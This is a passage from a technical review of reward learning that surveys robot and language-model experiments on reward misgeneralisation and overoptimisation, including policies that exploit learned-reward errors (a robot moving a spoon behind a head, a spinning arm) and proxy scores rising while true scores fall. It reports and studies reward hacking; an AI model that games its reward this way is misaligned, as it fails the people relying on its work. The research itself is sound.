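| 10 cm in front | −10 | −10 |
| At the mouth | 0 | 0 |
| 20 cm behind | −20 | 20 |

The two rules agree on every position in front of the face, but the learned score keeps rising beyond the mouth. The policy therefore moved the spoon towards the back of the head, and even behind it.

The spinning arm came from a weaker pattern. In the reaching data, joints moved slightly faster in attempts with high true scores, and the reward model gave joint speed a small positive weight. This made little difference at the speeds in the training data. But speed has a far larger range than the other inputs, so a policy that folded its arm and spun very fast earned more reward from speed than it could have earned by reaching the target. The same reward model correctly ranked a folded, motionless arm below a successful reach. In the scratching task,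 the reward model gave too much weight to the motion of two joints, and the robot turned the end of its arm in circles near the itch.

These failures resemble the underdetermined example of correctness and length, except that the wrong rules in that example fitted every label. The reward models for reaching and scratching misranked 4.6% of their own training pairs, or about 2,400 comparisons, while the true score would have ranked every pair correctly. The labels therefore contained some evidence against the learned rule, but training did not use it.

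### Changing the inputs, the network and the labels

Tien and colleagues varied several parts of the setup to see what made the problem better or worse. One was the set of distractor features, which are inputs that have no effect on the true score, such as joint speed in the reaching task. With the labels unchanged, removing all of these features greatly improved the reaching policy, and performance fell almost linearly as the team added them back. Removing them did not help in the feeding task, because the misleading input there was the spoon's position relative to the mouth, which the true score depends on.

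Larger networks gave mixed results. In one comparison, a larger reward model was closer to the true score on the training data but further from it on the states that the policy reached. But in the feeding task with the most data, success rose steadily with network size. One feeding run elsewhere in the paper reached 97.3%, almost as good as training on the true score. Its reported divergence is identical to that of a network with three layers of 256 units, so the larger network probably explains the gain over the 60.3% in the table. If so, the small network contributed as much to the feeding failure as the labels did. The data included a few states behind the mouth, and a larger network may have learned from them.

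To test label noise, Tien and colleagues simulated four imperfect annotators:

- One made mistakes at the rate the Bradley-Terry formula predicts.
- One gave less weight to the early part of each attempt.
- One chose the wrong answer 10% of the time.
- One skipped any pair in which both attempts were poor.

Label noise made the policies much worse while test accuracy stayed high. The Bradley-Terry annotator mislabelled under 3% of pairs. In the feeding task, the reward model trained on those labels was slightly closer to the true score on the training data than one trained on perfect labels, but further from it on the states that its policy reached. Adding more data with the same share of mistakes appeared to worsen the results. Skalse and colleagues' proof that such mistakes can help requires many labels for each pair, and here each pair had one.

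When the annotator skipped pairs of poor attempts, every remaining label was correct and the reward model's test accuracy was at least as high as with the full set, yet the policy was far worse. This shows the importance of coverage, because the skipped pairs would have provided information about how bad attempts compare with each other.

Hiding a cause of the score from the reward model did even more damage. When the feeding reward model could not observe the food, success fell from 97.3% to 4.0%, and the robot brought the spoon to the mouth after spilling its contents. A policy with the same restricted view succeeded 99.0% of the time when it trained on the true score, so the restriction mattered only for the reward model. Correct labels cannot fix this, because they may depend on something the reward model cannot detect.

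The scratching task is the strongest evidence against blaming the labels. The learned reward still failed with perfect preferences, more data, larger networks, all the relevant inputs and no distractors. Performance improved greatly only when Tien and colleagues added an input called "scratched", which indicated whether the robot had just made a proper scratching motion. The reward model could in principle have learned to compute this from contact position, previous position and force. But these matter only in combination, and the network mostly learned steady trends in single inputs. The hand-made input is close to a success detector, so adding it shows where the difficulty lies but isn't much of a general remedy.

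### Two repairs that failed

Since the policies had moved away from the training data, Tien and colleagues tried penalising this shift. They trained a classifier to tell the reward model's training data from the states that an optimised policy reached, used it to estimate the KL divergence, and subtracted a multiple of that estimate from the score. They tried four penalty strengths from 0.01 to 10, and none helped. They did not update the classifier while training the new policy, so the policy could exploit the classifier's errors as well as the reward model's. The result is therefore stronger evidence against this penalty than against penalties in general. For language models, developers can usually calculate the divergence from the two policies' own probabilities, without a classifier.

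They also made a preliminary attempt to label the policy's own behaviour. In each of 50 rounds, they took 10 attempts from the latest policy, compared them with the original attempts and with each other, and added these comparisons, correctly labelled, to the dataset. They then trained the reward model and policy a little further. Test error was very low, but the policy still performed poorly.

This result suggests that coverage isn't the whole problem, because the new labels were correct and covered the behaviour that the reward model was overrating. But the trial was small, adding at most 500 attempts, and each round continued from a reward model that had already learned the wrong rule. Retraining from scratch on the enlarged dataset might have worked better.

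### Later robot experiments

The original tests used small networks and attempts from one family of policies. For the reaching task, Tien and colleagues also tried attempts from saved versions of a policy at different stages of its training, but the results were no better. Later work has used images and pretrained networks, though usually to study a different question.

In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) deliberately tied colour to size in the training data. Their simulated robot handles one of two cubes, and the label always favours the attempt with the larger one. In the training data for each task, the larger cube always has the same colour, but at test time the colours are swapped. The table shows the pairwise accuracy of ordinary Bradley-Terry reward models, each trained on a single task.

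| Task | Measurements, training colours | Measurements, swapped | Images, training colours | Images, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick | 98.0% | 54.0% | 83.3% | 16.7% |
| Push | 100% | 98.7% | 100% | 61.0% |
| Place | 100% | 83.0% | 98.0% | 46.0% |
| Pull | 100% | 86.7% | 100% | 5.3% |

The picking model's 83.3% and 16.7% add up to 100%, as we would expect from a model that chose by colour alone. When the inputs listed each cube's size as a number, the reward models relied on size much more often. The labels followed the same rule in both cases, so the difference probably comes from how easy each property was to extract from the input.

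More labels of the same kind helped only modestly. Hwang and colleagues used measurements to train one reward model on both picking and placing, and raised the number of comparisons per task from 200 to 2,000. Accuracy with swapped colours rose from 57.3% to 69.3% for picking and from 66.7% to 76.7% for placing.

Training on varied tasks helped more, at least for images. The larger cube was red in two of the four tasks and blue in the other two, so a model trained on all four could not rely on the same colour in every task. Its accuracy with swapped colours was 53.3% for picking and 58.7% for pulling, compared with 16.7% and 5.3% for the single-task models. It was also trained on four times as many labels, which may have contributed. Training on only picking and pushing, which had opposite colours, left accuracy for picking at 16.7%.

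Hwang and colleagues' own method attaches a reason to each label, such as "the cube is larger". A frozen language model turns the reason into a direction in the reward model's internal representation, and training pushes the reward model to predict the preference from differences along that direction. With images and all four tasks, accuracy on swapped colours rose to 96–100%. In the experiments with measurements, giving reasons for only a quarter of the pairs raised accuracy on the picking task from 54.0% to 78.3%. A reason adds information to a label without requiring a new input, but these reasons were synthetic and always correct. Real annotators may give vague or mistaken ones.

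Pretraining does not remove the problem either, though the evidence is less clear. In *Rewarding DINO*, Krack, Jülg and colleagues (2026) trained a scoring model on top of a frozen, pretrained vision network, using pairs that they ranked by the true scores of 24 simulated tasks. Pairwise accuracy fell from 93% on opening a drawer, which was in the training data, to 51% on closing one, which was not. They attribute this drop to the true score for closing, which is mostly either zero or full marks, while their model predicts gradual progress. On expert attempts alone, rank correlation fell less sharply, from 0.94 to 0.72.

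Krack and colleagues tried eight tasks, all from the training set, and policies trained with this model solved most of them. But the main reward was still the simulator's true success signal. The scoring model only added credit for changes in its score from one step to the next, and these credits largely cancel if the robot returns to where it started. These policies could therefore gain much less reward from the scoring model's errors than Tien and colleagues' policies could.

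In *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, a survey of 114 methods, Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out that a success detector can reject only the kinds of failure that its negative examples cover, and that adding more successful demonstrations may not change this. Luo and colleagues tested suitable negative examples in the drawer experiments described earlier. They trained a simple classifier on camera features from 384 attempts, which they labelled correctly from the simulator's records. Of these attempts, 288 came from policies in earlier stages of the project, including policies optimised against learned scores.

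The classifier served as the reward for a policy that began with 23.0% successes and 16.6% wrong-drawer failures. Successes rose by 15.8 percentage points, and wrong-drawer failures fell by 1.2 points, which is within the margin of error. From the same starting point, the general-purpose reward model Robometer raised successes by 8.4 points and wrong-drawer failures by 3.8. The classifier did about as well as the simulator's own measure of task completion, which raised successes by 13.3 points.

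A few hundred correct labels worked here where 52,326 had failed for scratching, but the tasks are too different to compare directly. Robometer and the classifier differ in architecture and training as well as in which failures their data covered, so the gain may not come from coverage alone. The optimisation was also fairly mild. Training ended with the policies succeeding in about 39% of attempts, and longer training might have exposed errors in the classifier too.

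## Language models: scorers trained on labels from a known judge

Researchers can write a formula for a simulated robot's true score, but not for the quality of a chatbot's answer. Experiments on language models therefore usually use a judge, a large reward model already trained on human preferences, and treat its scores as the truth. The judge labels pairs of answers in place of people, and the researchers train smaller reward models, called proxies, on those labels. They then use a proxy to select answers or to train a language model, and score the resulting answers with the judge.

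This setup is artificial, but it gives researchers control over label errors that they don't have with human labels. They can make every label correct by always choosing the answer with the higher judge score, then add exactly as much noise as they like. They can also get the true scores of millions of answers, which would cost far too much if people had to rate them.

### The original experiment

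*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) introduced this design at OpenAI. The judge, which came from the early OpenAI assistant InstructGPT, had 6 billion parameters, and the proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion. A 1.2-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 answered a broad range of instructions. The judge scored pairs of these answers and always marked the higher-scoring one as preferred. Gao and colleagues kept a tenth of the resulting 100,000 comparisons for testing.

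They optimised against the proxies with reinforcement learning and with best-of-n, which used up to 60,000 draws per prompt. Under both methods the proxy score kept rising, while the true score rose for a while and then fell. They call this fall overoptimisation.

To describe it they used the distance $d$, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the original one. For best-of-n, 1,000 draws give a divergence of 5.9 and 60,000 draws give 10. If $R$ is the average true score, counted from the original policy's average, the fitted curve for best-of-n is

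$$R_{\text{BoN}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

and the one for reinforcement learning is

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

Here $\alpha$ sets how fast the true score rises at first, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the proxy's errors reduce it. Both depend on the proxy and the optimisation method.

The best-of-n curve has slope $\alpha - 2\beta d$, so it peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$. Putting that distance back into the formula gives the height of the peak:

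$$R_{\max} = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}\left(\alpha - \frac{\alpha}{2}\right) = \frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta}$$

The true score returns to its starting value at twice the distance of the peak. The table shows an example with invented values, $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, and scores in standard deviations of the judge's score.

| Draws per prompt | $d$ | Gain, $\alpha d$ | Loss, $\beta d^2$ | True score |
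|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.18 | 1.18 | 0.35 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 2.43 | 1.48 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 3.16 | 2.50 | 0.66 |

Past 147 draws, paying for more answers makes the result worse. The decline is slow because the divergence grows only with the logarithm of n, and it would take about 24 million draws to cancel the entire gain. A modest improvement in the proxy that brought $\beta$ to 0.2 would raise the peak to 1.25 and move it out to about 1,400 draws.

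The curve for reinforcement learning peaks where $\ln d = \alpha/\beta - 1$, at a height of $\beta d$. Its slope is infinite at $d = 0$, so Gao and colleagues acknowledge that it can't be right at the very start of training.

They chose both formulas by trying different shapes until they found ones that fitted the data, which is usually a reason to distrust a formula. But they settled on the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to 1,000 draws, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy score, which in practice is the only score a developer can see.

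Independent errors like those in the earlier bell-curve example can't explain why the true score falls, because they would shrink the gain without reversing it. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to optimised answers leaving the proxy's training distribution, where a shortcut feature such as length may no longer correlate with quality, but they didn't test this directly. Rare terrible answers that the proxy overrates, as in the best-of-100 example, would also produce a fall, even if such answers occasionally appear in training.

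### Network size, data and the KL penalty

With the same 90,000 correct labels, larger proxies overoptimised less. The coefficients changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the number of parameters. In reinforcement learning, $\alpha$ was nearly the same for every size, so the benefit came from a smaller $\beta$. As in the robot feeding task, some of the failure that might be blamed on the labels comes from using a small network.

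More labels also helped. Gao and colleagues varied the dataset size for a proxy with 12 million parameters, and larger datasets gave higher true scores and a weaker decline. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training longer on the same comparisons helped much less than adding new ones. Random guessing gives a loss of 0.693. One pass over 2,000 comparisons reduced the loss on held-out pairs to 0.686, and four passes reduced it to 0.684. A single pass over 8,000 different comparisons reduced it to 0.655 and clearly improved the true score after optimisation.

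A stronger policy did not exploit the proxy more. When Gao and colleagues replaced the 1.2-billion-parameter policy with one of 6 billion, optimisation raised the true score less, but the true score peaked at almost the same divergence, and the gap between proxy and true score was almost the same. They compared only two sizes and warn that neither model was capable enough to manipulate a proxy deliberately, so the result might not hold for a more capable policy.

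Reinforcement learning has to move the policy much further than best-of-n, measured by KL divergence, to produce the same gain or the same damage. A KL limit that is safe for one method is therefore a poor guide to what is safe for the other. When the judge's score is plotted against the proxy score instead, the two methods look fairly similar, though reinforcement learning reaches a somewhat higher peak.

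Gao and colleagues' result on the KL penalty is discouraging. Developers add this penalty hoping for a better true score at a given divergence from the starting model. In Gao and colleagues' runs, it raised the proxy score at any given divergence but made no measurable difference to the true score. The penalty only made training settle earlier, much like stopping an unpenalised run at that point. They caution that the result may be sensitive to training settings.

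Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeated the experiment with open models, using a 7-billion-parameter judge, proxies of 7 million to 1.3 billion parameters and a 1.4-billion-parameter policy. They mainly studied combinations of proxies, but they also tested the penalty with single proxies, using data in which a quarter of the labels were wrong. Only a penalty weight of 0.2 eliminated overoptimisation, and it significantly reduced performance. This fits the idea that the penalty acts like early stopping, because a penalty strong enough to prevent the judge's score from falling can also prevent much of its earlier rise.

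### Adding wrong labels

Gao and colleagues found overoptimisation even though their labels contained no errors, so correct labels are not enough to prevent it. How much wrong labels worsen it is a separate question. Coste and colleagues chose 25% label noise because human annotators often disagree at about that rate.

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, 2025) compared noisy and clean labels directly while testing HedgeTune, their method for choosing how hard to optimise. They took Coste and colleagues' collection of 12,600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts and trained proxies with 44 million parameters on 10,000, 20,000, 46,000 or 80,000 pairs. For each size, they made one dataset with correct labels and one with 25% of labels flipped, and repeated every run with four random seeds. They then applied best-of-n to 800 prompts.

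Overoptimisation appeared in some runs with perfect labels, and was more pronounced with flipped labels and with less data. But the runs were erratic. In some, the true score fell from the first extra draws, so it was best not to use the proxy at all. In a few of the noisy runs, the true score stayed flat or fell over a long range and then suddenly improved. Khalaf and colleagues suggest that errors may show up sooner in proxies trained on more data, so that the true score declines immediately instead of rising first. If so, a run without the usual rise and fall isn't necessarily better.

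Noise and scarcity should do similar damage because both reduce the total information in the labels. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, flipping a quarter of the labels at random leaves each label with at most a quarter of its original information about the gap between two scores. By that rough guide, 80,000 noisy pairs are worth at most 20,000 clean ones.

*AlpacaFarm* (2023), which uses prompted language models to simulate human annotators, provides the strongest evidence for blaming the labels. Its reward models have 7 billion parameters, and its best-of-n experiments generally go up to 1,024 draws. With the simulated annotators' labels unaltered, the quality of the selected answers kept improving with more draws. Overoptimisation appeared when *AlpacaFarm* randomly flipped 25% or 35% of the labels, but not when it flipped 17.5%.

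Labels from real people did produce overoptimisation in the same setup. *AlpacaFarm* attributes this partly to inconsistency. A single human annotation differed from the majority verdict about 35% of the time, compared with 10% for a GPT-4 annotator that always gave its most likely answer. People may also have differed from GPT-4 in ways unrelated to consistency.

The simulator also gives an idea of how much label noise harms training. Human raters preferred the starting model's answers to those of a fixed reference model 44% of the time. This rose to 50% after reinforcement learning on the consistent GPT-4 labels, but was 43% after reinforcement learning on the noisy simulated labels, which is no improvement. The noisy labels also came from a pool of 13 annotators, two of which were instructed to favour long or short answers, so noise was not the only difference. Even so, the effect is large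 given that the kind of input stayed the same.

These results don't really contradict Gao and colleagues. The *AlpacaFarm* reward models were larger than any of their proxies, and 1,024 draws is early on a curve that they followed to 60,000. If $\beta$ is small enough, the peak lies beyond the range of the experiment, but noise can bring it back within range. Accurate labels might eliminate overoptimisation in practice for a developer who never uses more than a few hundred draws, but one who optimises much harder can't rely on that.

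### How slowly more comparisons help

Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad and colleagues supplied one in 2026, with the $\sqrt{\ln M}$ ceiling derived earlier, and tested it with larger, newer models. Their judge was a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama, and their proxies were Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The prompts came from a public collection of real chatbot requests, about a third of them on coding.

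They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They then sampled up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts and recorded each proxy's peak, the highest average true score it reached at any number of samples. They fitted the curve $a + b\sqrt{\ln M}$ to the ten peaks for each setting, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. The table shows the best-of-n $R^2$, the share of the variation between peaks that the curve explains.

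| Proxy | Correct labels | A third of labels flipped |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.992 | 0.951 |
| 1.7 billion | 0.989 | 0.963 |
| 4 billion | 0.972 | not tested |

For the smallest proxy with correct labels, a straight line in $M$ explains only 57% of the variation. A curve in $\ln M$ explains 99.0%, almost as much as the square root, so the experiment is stronger evidence for steeply diminishing returns than for the exact formula. The fit was about as good when Aouad and colleagues replaced best-of-n with an idealised version of reinforcement learning. It also held even though the judge's scores for a single prompt did not follow the bell curve that the theory assumes.

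On the fitted curve, increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to about 10,000 gives half the improvement of increasing it from 600 to 300,000.

The noisy labels followed the Bradley-Terry formula, and 33.6% of them differed from the correct ones. The high $R^2$ values show that the peaks still grew with data along a curve of the same shape, but they don't show how high the peaks were, because a much lower curve of that shape would fit just as well. If randomly flipping a quarter of the labels makes 300,000 comparisons only as useful as 75,000 correct ones, the curve for correct labels implies losing roughly a fifth of the improvement gained between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The true loss could be larger, since noise may do more than reduce the effective size of the dataset.

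Two features of the experiment make the data look more useful than it might be to a developer. Aouad and colleagues used the judge to find the best number of draws for each proxy, whereas a developer has to guess when to stop. They also enlarged the dataset by adding prompts, from two to 1,000, with 300 pairs for each. Collecting more pairs for the same few prompts might have helped much less.

### The judge is also a model

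All the results so far treat the judge's scores as the correct measure of a good answer. Gao and colleagues print the answers that one small proxy selected for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" It picked a sponge, the usual solution, from 10 draws, and the judge scored this 0.48. It picked a tornado from 100 draws, which scored −0.34, and a pothole from 30,000 draws, described as a structural vulnerability that lets water in, which scored 0.55. Under the experiment's rules, the pothole is therefore the better answer, and any label preferring the sponge would be an error.

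Comparing a proxy with its judge requires only a fixed standard, but "correct" here means faithful to the judge. Gao and colleagues say their main limitation is that the design leaves out any gap between the labels and what people want. A low rate of overoptimisation against a judge is therefore an optimistic estimate of how the same method would do when judged by what people want.

The judge is also nearly always larger than the proxies. Coste and colleagues chose a larger judge to imitate human preferences, which are presumably too complex for a network of limited size to capture. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) does the same, and switches to a stronger judge when its proxies get bigger. This is a reasonable way to imitate people, but it makes the effect of the labels harder to isolate, because a network with 3 million parameters may be unable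 to reproduce a judge with 6 billion however many comparisons it is trained on. Training a proxy of the same size as the judge, from the same starting point, would help to separate lack of capacity from lack of information.

Best-of-n also tests a fairly narrow kind of unfamiliarity. In Gao and colleagues' setup, the policy that wrote the training answers also writes the candidates, so every answer that best-of-n selects could have appeared in the training data. But of the 180,000 answers in their 90,000 training comparisons, only about three will rank in the top one in 60,000 for their prompt. The proxy therefore has to score answers selected from 60,000 candidates after training on almost none like them.

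Errors in that region are the ones that matter. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) calculates what happens when a proxy reverses the ranking of only the best answers. The results look acceptable under light optimisation, then collapse as the model diverges further from its starting point. A proxy that ranks the best answers accurately is good enough to guide training, even if it ranks the rest badly. Khalaf and colleagues found a similar result with 60,000 summaries of one Reddit post. When they reversed a proxy's ranking among the top 5% to 20% of summaries, the true score eventually fell as they drew more summaries to choose from. Hardly any extra labels from the same source compare two excellent answers, which helps to explain why they improve the proxy so little. None of the experiments varied which answers the judge labelled while holding the number of labels fixed, so they leave open whether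 a few thousand labels on excellent answers would do better than another 100,000 ordinary ones.

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) come closer to a real change of inputs in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*. They trained a judge with 32 billion parameters on pairs of Reddit stories, using readers' votes as labels, and it agreed with the votes on 79% of new pairs. They then used the judge to relabel other stories by human writers, and trained proxies of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on these labels. Finally, they used the proxies to train policies to write stories. The proxies had therefore learned from human writing but had to score machine writing, which changed as the policy improved.

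All the proxies learned from the same judge's labels, but their accuracy on the human stories was a poor predictor of how good a policy they would train. Proxies that reasoned in writing before giving a verdict matched the judge more often than proxies that gave only a verdict. Yet in seven of eight matched comparisons, the policy trained with the verdict-only proxy reached a higher peak rating from the judge. Raychev and colleagues also trained the two kinds of proxy differently, so the reasoning itself may not explain the result. One reasoning proxy agreed with the judge 79.2% of the time partway through its training and 82.3% at the end, but the earlier version trained the better policy.

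Using a larger proxy helped here, as it had for Gao and colleagues. With a 4-billion-parameter policy, the best results came from the largest verdict-only proxy, which had 14 billion parameters. Loosening the constraint that keeps the policy close to its starting point also raised the judge's ratings, and the loosest of the five settings gave the best result.

But those ratings may be unreliable. The judge had also learned from human stories, so it may not score machine-written ones accurately. It also belonged to the same model family as the proxies and gave only verdicts. When Raychev and colleagues showed 80 pairs of stories to a different and larger judge, it preferred the stories from policies with verdict-only proxies in 42 pairs, which is close to chance. In one of the runs that the original judge had rated highly, 94% of the stories opened with the same line, a repetition that a judge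 can't detect when it sees only two stories at a time.

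## Tests of trained scorers on new datasets

Experiments with a known judge provide exact true scores, but a model supplies the labels. Researchers can also train a scoring model on one preference dataset and test it on another. Nobody optimises against the score, so the test measures only how well the scoring model handles inputs that somebody else gathered. But researchers no longer control the standard of judgement, so if accuracy falls on the new dataset, the scoring model may have learned a bad rule or the new annotators may have applied a different standard.

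### Translated posts and summaries

One early test avoided this problem by changing the inputs but not what counts as a good answer. In *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) tested a public reward model on pairs of summaries of English posts, a kind of data it had been trained on. They machine-translated the posts, the summaries or both into French, Spanish and German. The better summary should remain better in translation, so the original labels should still apply.

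The calibration measure sorts the reward model's predictions into ten bands by confidence. It then averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bands, giving more weight to bands that contain more predictions.

| Posts | Summaries | Pairwise accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
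| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

The reward model lost about 30% of its advantage over chance when LeVine and colleagues translated the summaries, but only 9% when they translated the posts. They also inserted, deleted and replaced words at random, and accuracy fell less than they expected even when they scrambled the posts completely. The reward model must therefore have scored each summary largely without using the post. That may be enough to detect clumsy writing, but it can't show that a fluent summary misreports the post.

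Calibration was worst for summaries that were only slightly garbled, because accuracy fell faster than confidence. With heavy garbling, confidence also fell sharply and calibration became better than on clean text, though it is unclear whether the original labels are still valid for such garbled summaries. A developer who relies on low confidence as a warning would therefore catch gibberish but could miss moderately unfamiliar answers.

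LeVine and colleagues also tried to detect unfamiliar pairs from the scores alone, treating a pair as unfamiliar if both summaries scored low. This method rated a pair with translated summaries as more unfamiliar than an English pair 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That result is perhaps surprising, since the Bradley-Terry loss constrains only the gap between two scores, not their overall level.

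### Explicit and implicit scores

Two scoring models can learn from exactly the same labels and still generalise differently because they compute the score differently. The best-studied case involves direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular alternative to RLHF that trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The trained language model can still score answers. If $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability it gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability before training, the score is

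$$r(x, y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

where $\beta$ is a fixed constant. An answer that training has made ten times as likely scores $2.3\beta$, and one that training has made half as likely scores $-0.7\beta$. DPO puts these scores into the same Bradley-Terry loss that ordinary reward models use. Researchers call the result an implicit reward model, and call the usual kind, with its own output layer for the score, an explicit one.

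Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, trained explicit and implicit reward models on three preference datasets, using three language models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. The explicit model was more accurate in only 52% of comparisons on new pairs from the training dataset, but in over 90% of comparisons on five other datasets. Under distribution shift, implicit models were 3% less accurate on average and 7% less accurate in the worst case.

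Those datasets differ in both prompts and responses, so Lin and colleagues also tested each kind of shift separately. To shift the prompts, they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles that the same team of annotators had labelled. To shift the responses, they kept the prompts and had a newer language model write the answers. The implicit model did worse in both tests.

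An implicit reward model can learn to recognise good answers without being able to write them. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) show this in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* They trained implicit and explicit models to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Such routes are easy to check but hard to find. The implicit model picked the valid route in 99.3% of new pairs, compared with 98.0% for the explicit model, although it couldn't produce a single valid route. This contradicts the common explanation that implicit models have a harder job because they must learn to write good answers, while explicit ones only have to recognise them.

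Their own explanation is that implicit models depend too much on the exact words of an answer. In an explicit model, the score is a weighted sum of the numbers in the language model's internal representation of the answer, written $h$. If those representations stay fixed, one training step on a preference pair changes the score of any other answer in proportion to

$$h_{\text{new}} \cdot (h_{\text{preferred}} - h_{\text{rejected}})$$

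Training a scorer on a preferred and a rejected answer raises its score for a new answer if the new answer's representation is more like the preferred answer's than the rejected one's. Language models tend to represent similar meanings similarly, so training can also affect the score of an answer that shares no words with either.

The implicit model works differently, as one-word answers show. Suppose annotators prefer "Yes" to "No". The language model gives each word a logit, $z$, and turns the logits into probabilities by dividing by a total over all words. That total is the same for both answers, so it cancels when we subtract one score from the other:

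$$r(\text{Yes}) - r(\text{No}) = \beta\big[(z_{\text{Yes}} - z_{\text{No}}) - (z^0_{\text{Yes}} - z^0_{\text{No}})\big]$$

Here $z^0$ is a logit before training. The loss depends only on the logits of the two words in the pair, so if the internal representations are fixed, training adjusts only the weights for those two words. "Sure" and "Nope" keep their original logits, so their scores remain tied however long training lasts. Razin and colleagues prove that under these assumptions an implicit model has exactly 50% accuracy on words it was not trained on, while an explicit one can do much better.

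With longer answers, an implicit model can do worse than tie and prefer the wrong answer. Raising the probability of the words in a preferred answer takes probability away from other words that would fit in the same places, including those of a paraphrase. Lowering the probability of a rejected answer likewise frees probability for its paraphrases. To test this, Razin and colleagues wrote four answers that agreed with a statement and four that disagreed, then trained explicit and implicit models to prefer agreement. Both kinds of model ranked the original answers perfectly. On paraphrases, explicit models still scored 100%, but implicit models scored 2% because they almost always preferred the disagreeing answer.

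They then trained both kinds on ordinary datasets, this time adjusting all the parameters. The table shows average pairwise accuracy for six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | New pairs from the same dataset | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | Those pairs, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
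| General chat | Maths and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Maths | New pairs from the same dataset | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Maths | Another maths dataset | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Maths | General chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The results support the explanation, most clearly in the fifth row, where the same labels produced near-perfect accuracy with one kind of score and near-chance accuracy with the other. But the third row is evidence against explicit models being more robust in general. After training on chat, the implicit models were ten points better on maths and code, and Razin and colleagues leave the reason open. The implicit models were also ten points worse on familiar chat data, where Lin and colleagues had found the two kinds of model tied.

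The last row is more informative about labels. Whether a maths solution is right is usually a matter of fact, so these labels should be unusually accurate. An explicit model trained on them was almost perfect on two maths datasets but no better than chance on chat and code. Rechecking the maths labels could hardly have fixed that failure.

### How much better labels help on unseen datasets

A more direct way to measure the value of accurate labels is to train two copies of a scoring model on the same dataset with labels of different quality. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) did this in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* while studying weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a strong model learns from a weaker model's labels. Researchers use this setup to imitate a future in which people must supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

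Le and colleagues chose three datasets about helpful answers and three about harmless ones. For each dataset, they first trained a small language model, with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, on half of the training pairs with the dataset's own labels. They then used the small model to label the other half, and trained an 8-billion-parameter model on those weak labels. They trained another 8-billion-parameter model on the dataset's own labels, which they call gold labels. They tested every model on new pairs from its own dataset and on the other two datasets in its category. They did this with both Llama and Qwen models, which gave 24 tests on unseen datasets, each averaged over three runs.

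The table gives averages calculated from their full results. They leave out the paper's own anchoring method, which changes how the strong model trains.

| Test | Gold labels | Weak labels |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, same dataset | 76.2% | 74.3% |
| Helpfulness, unseen datasets | 67.8% | 66.5% |
| Harmlessness, same dataset | 84.3% | 84.2% |
| Harmlessness, unseen datasets | 82.3% | 81.3% |

Gold labels improved accuracy on unseen datasets by 1.15 points on average. They improved it by almost as much on familiar data, 1.0 points, so they did little to protect against distribution shift specifically. The shift itself had a much larger effect. When tested on a second dataset, a model trained on gold labels from the first was 5.2 points less accurate than a model trained on gold labels from the second.

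Gold labels did better in 15 of the 24 tests and weak labels in nine. Many of the differences are small enough to be chance, but gold labels did better in nine of the 11 tests where the gap was larger than 1.5 points. Over half of their total advantage came from the four tests of models trained on HelpSteer3, where the average gain was 3.7 points, compared with 0.6 points in the other 20 tests. HelpSteer3's small size does not seem to explain this, since RAIL is less than half its size and shows a gain of only 0.7 points.

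On test pairs, the small models that supplied the weak labels agreed with the dataset's labels only 69% to 77% of the time for helpfulness and 70% to 89% for harmlessness. These disagreements did little harm, partly because the small models gave a probability for each pair instead of a verdict. When they were wrong, they may often have been unsure. A label that gives the wrong answer a 55% probability has very little effect on training, so it could do less damage than a confident human mistake.

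The gold labels also contain errors. Some come from people and some from GPT-4, and even the 8-billion-parameter models trained on Anthropic's helpfulness dataset predicted its labels correctly only 71% to 73% of the time. The experiment therefore compares fairly good labels with worse ones. Perfect labels might raise accuracy by more than a point, but they would have to raise it by several points to make up for the shift.

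### When the new annotators want something else

Part of the 5.2-point loss may come from disagreement between annotators rather than a failure of the scoring model. Suppose two teams of annotators agree on 90% of pairs (an invented figure). A model trained to predict the first team's labels could do so perfectly and still score only 90% on the second team's. More accurate labels from the first team could not raise that score.

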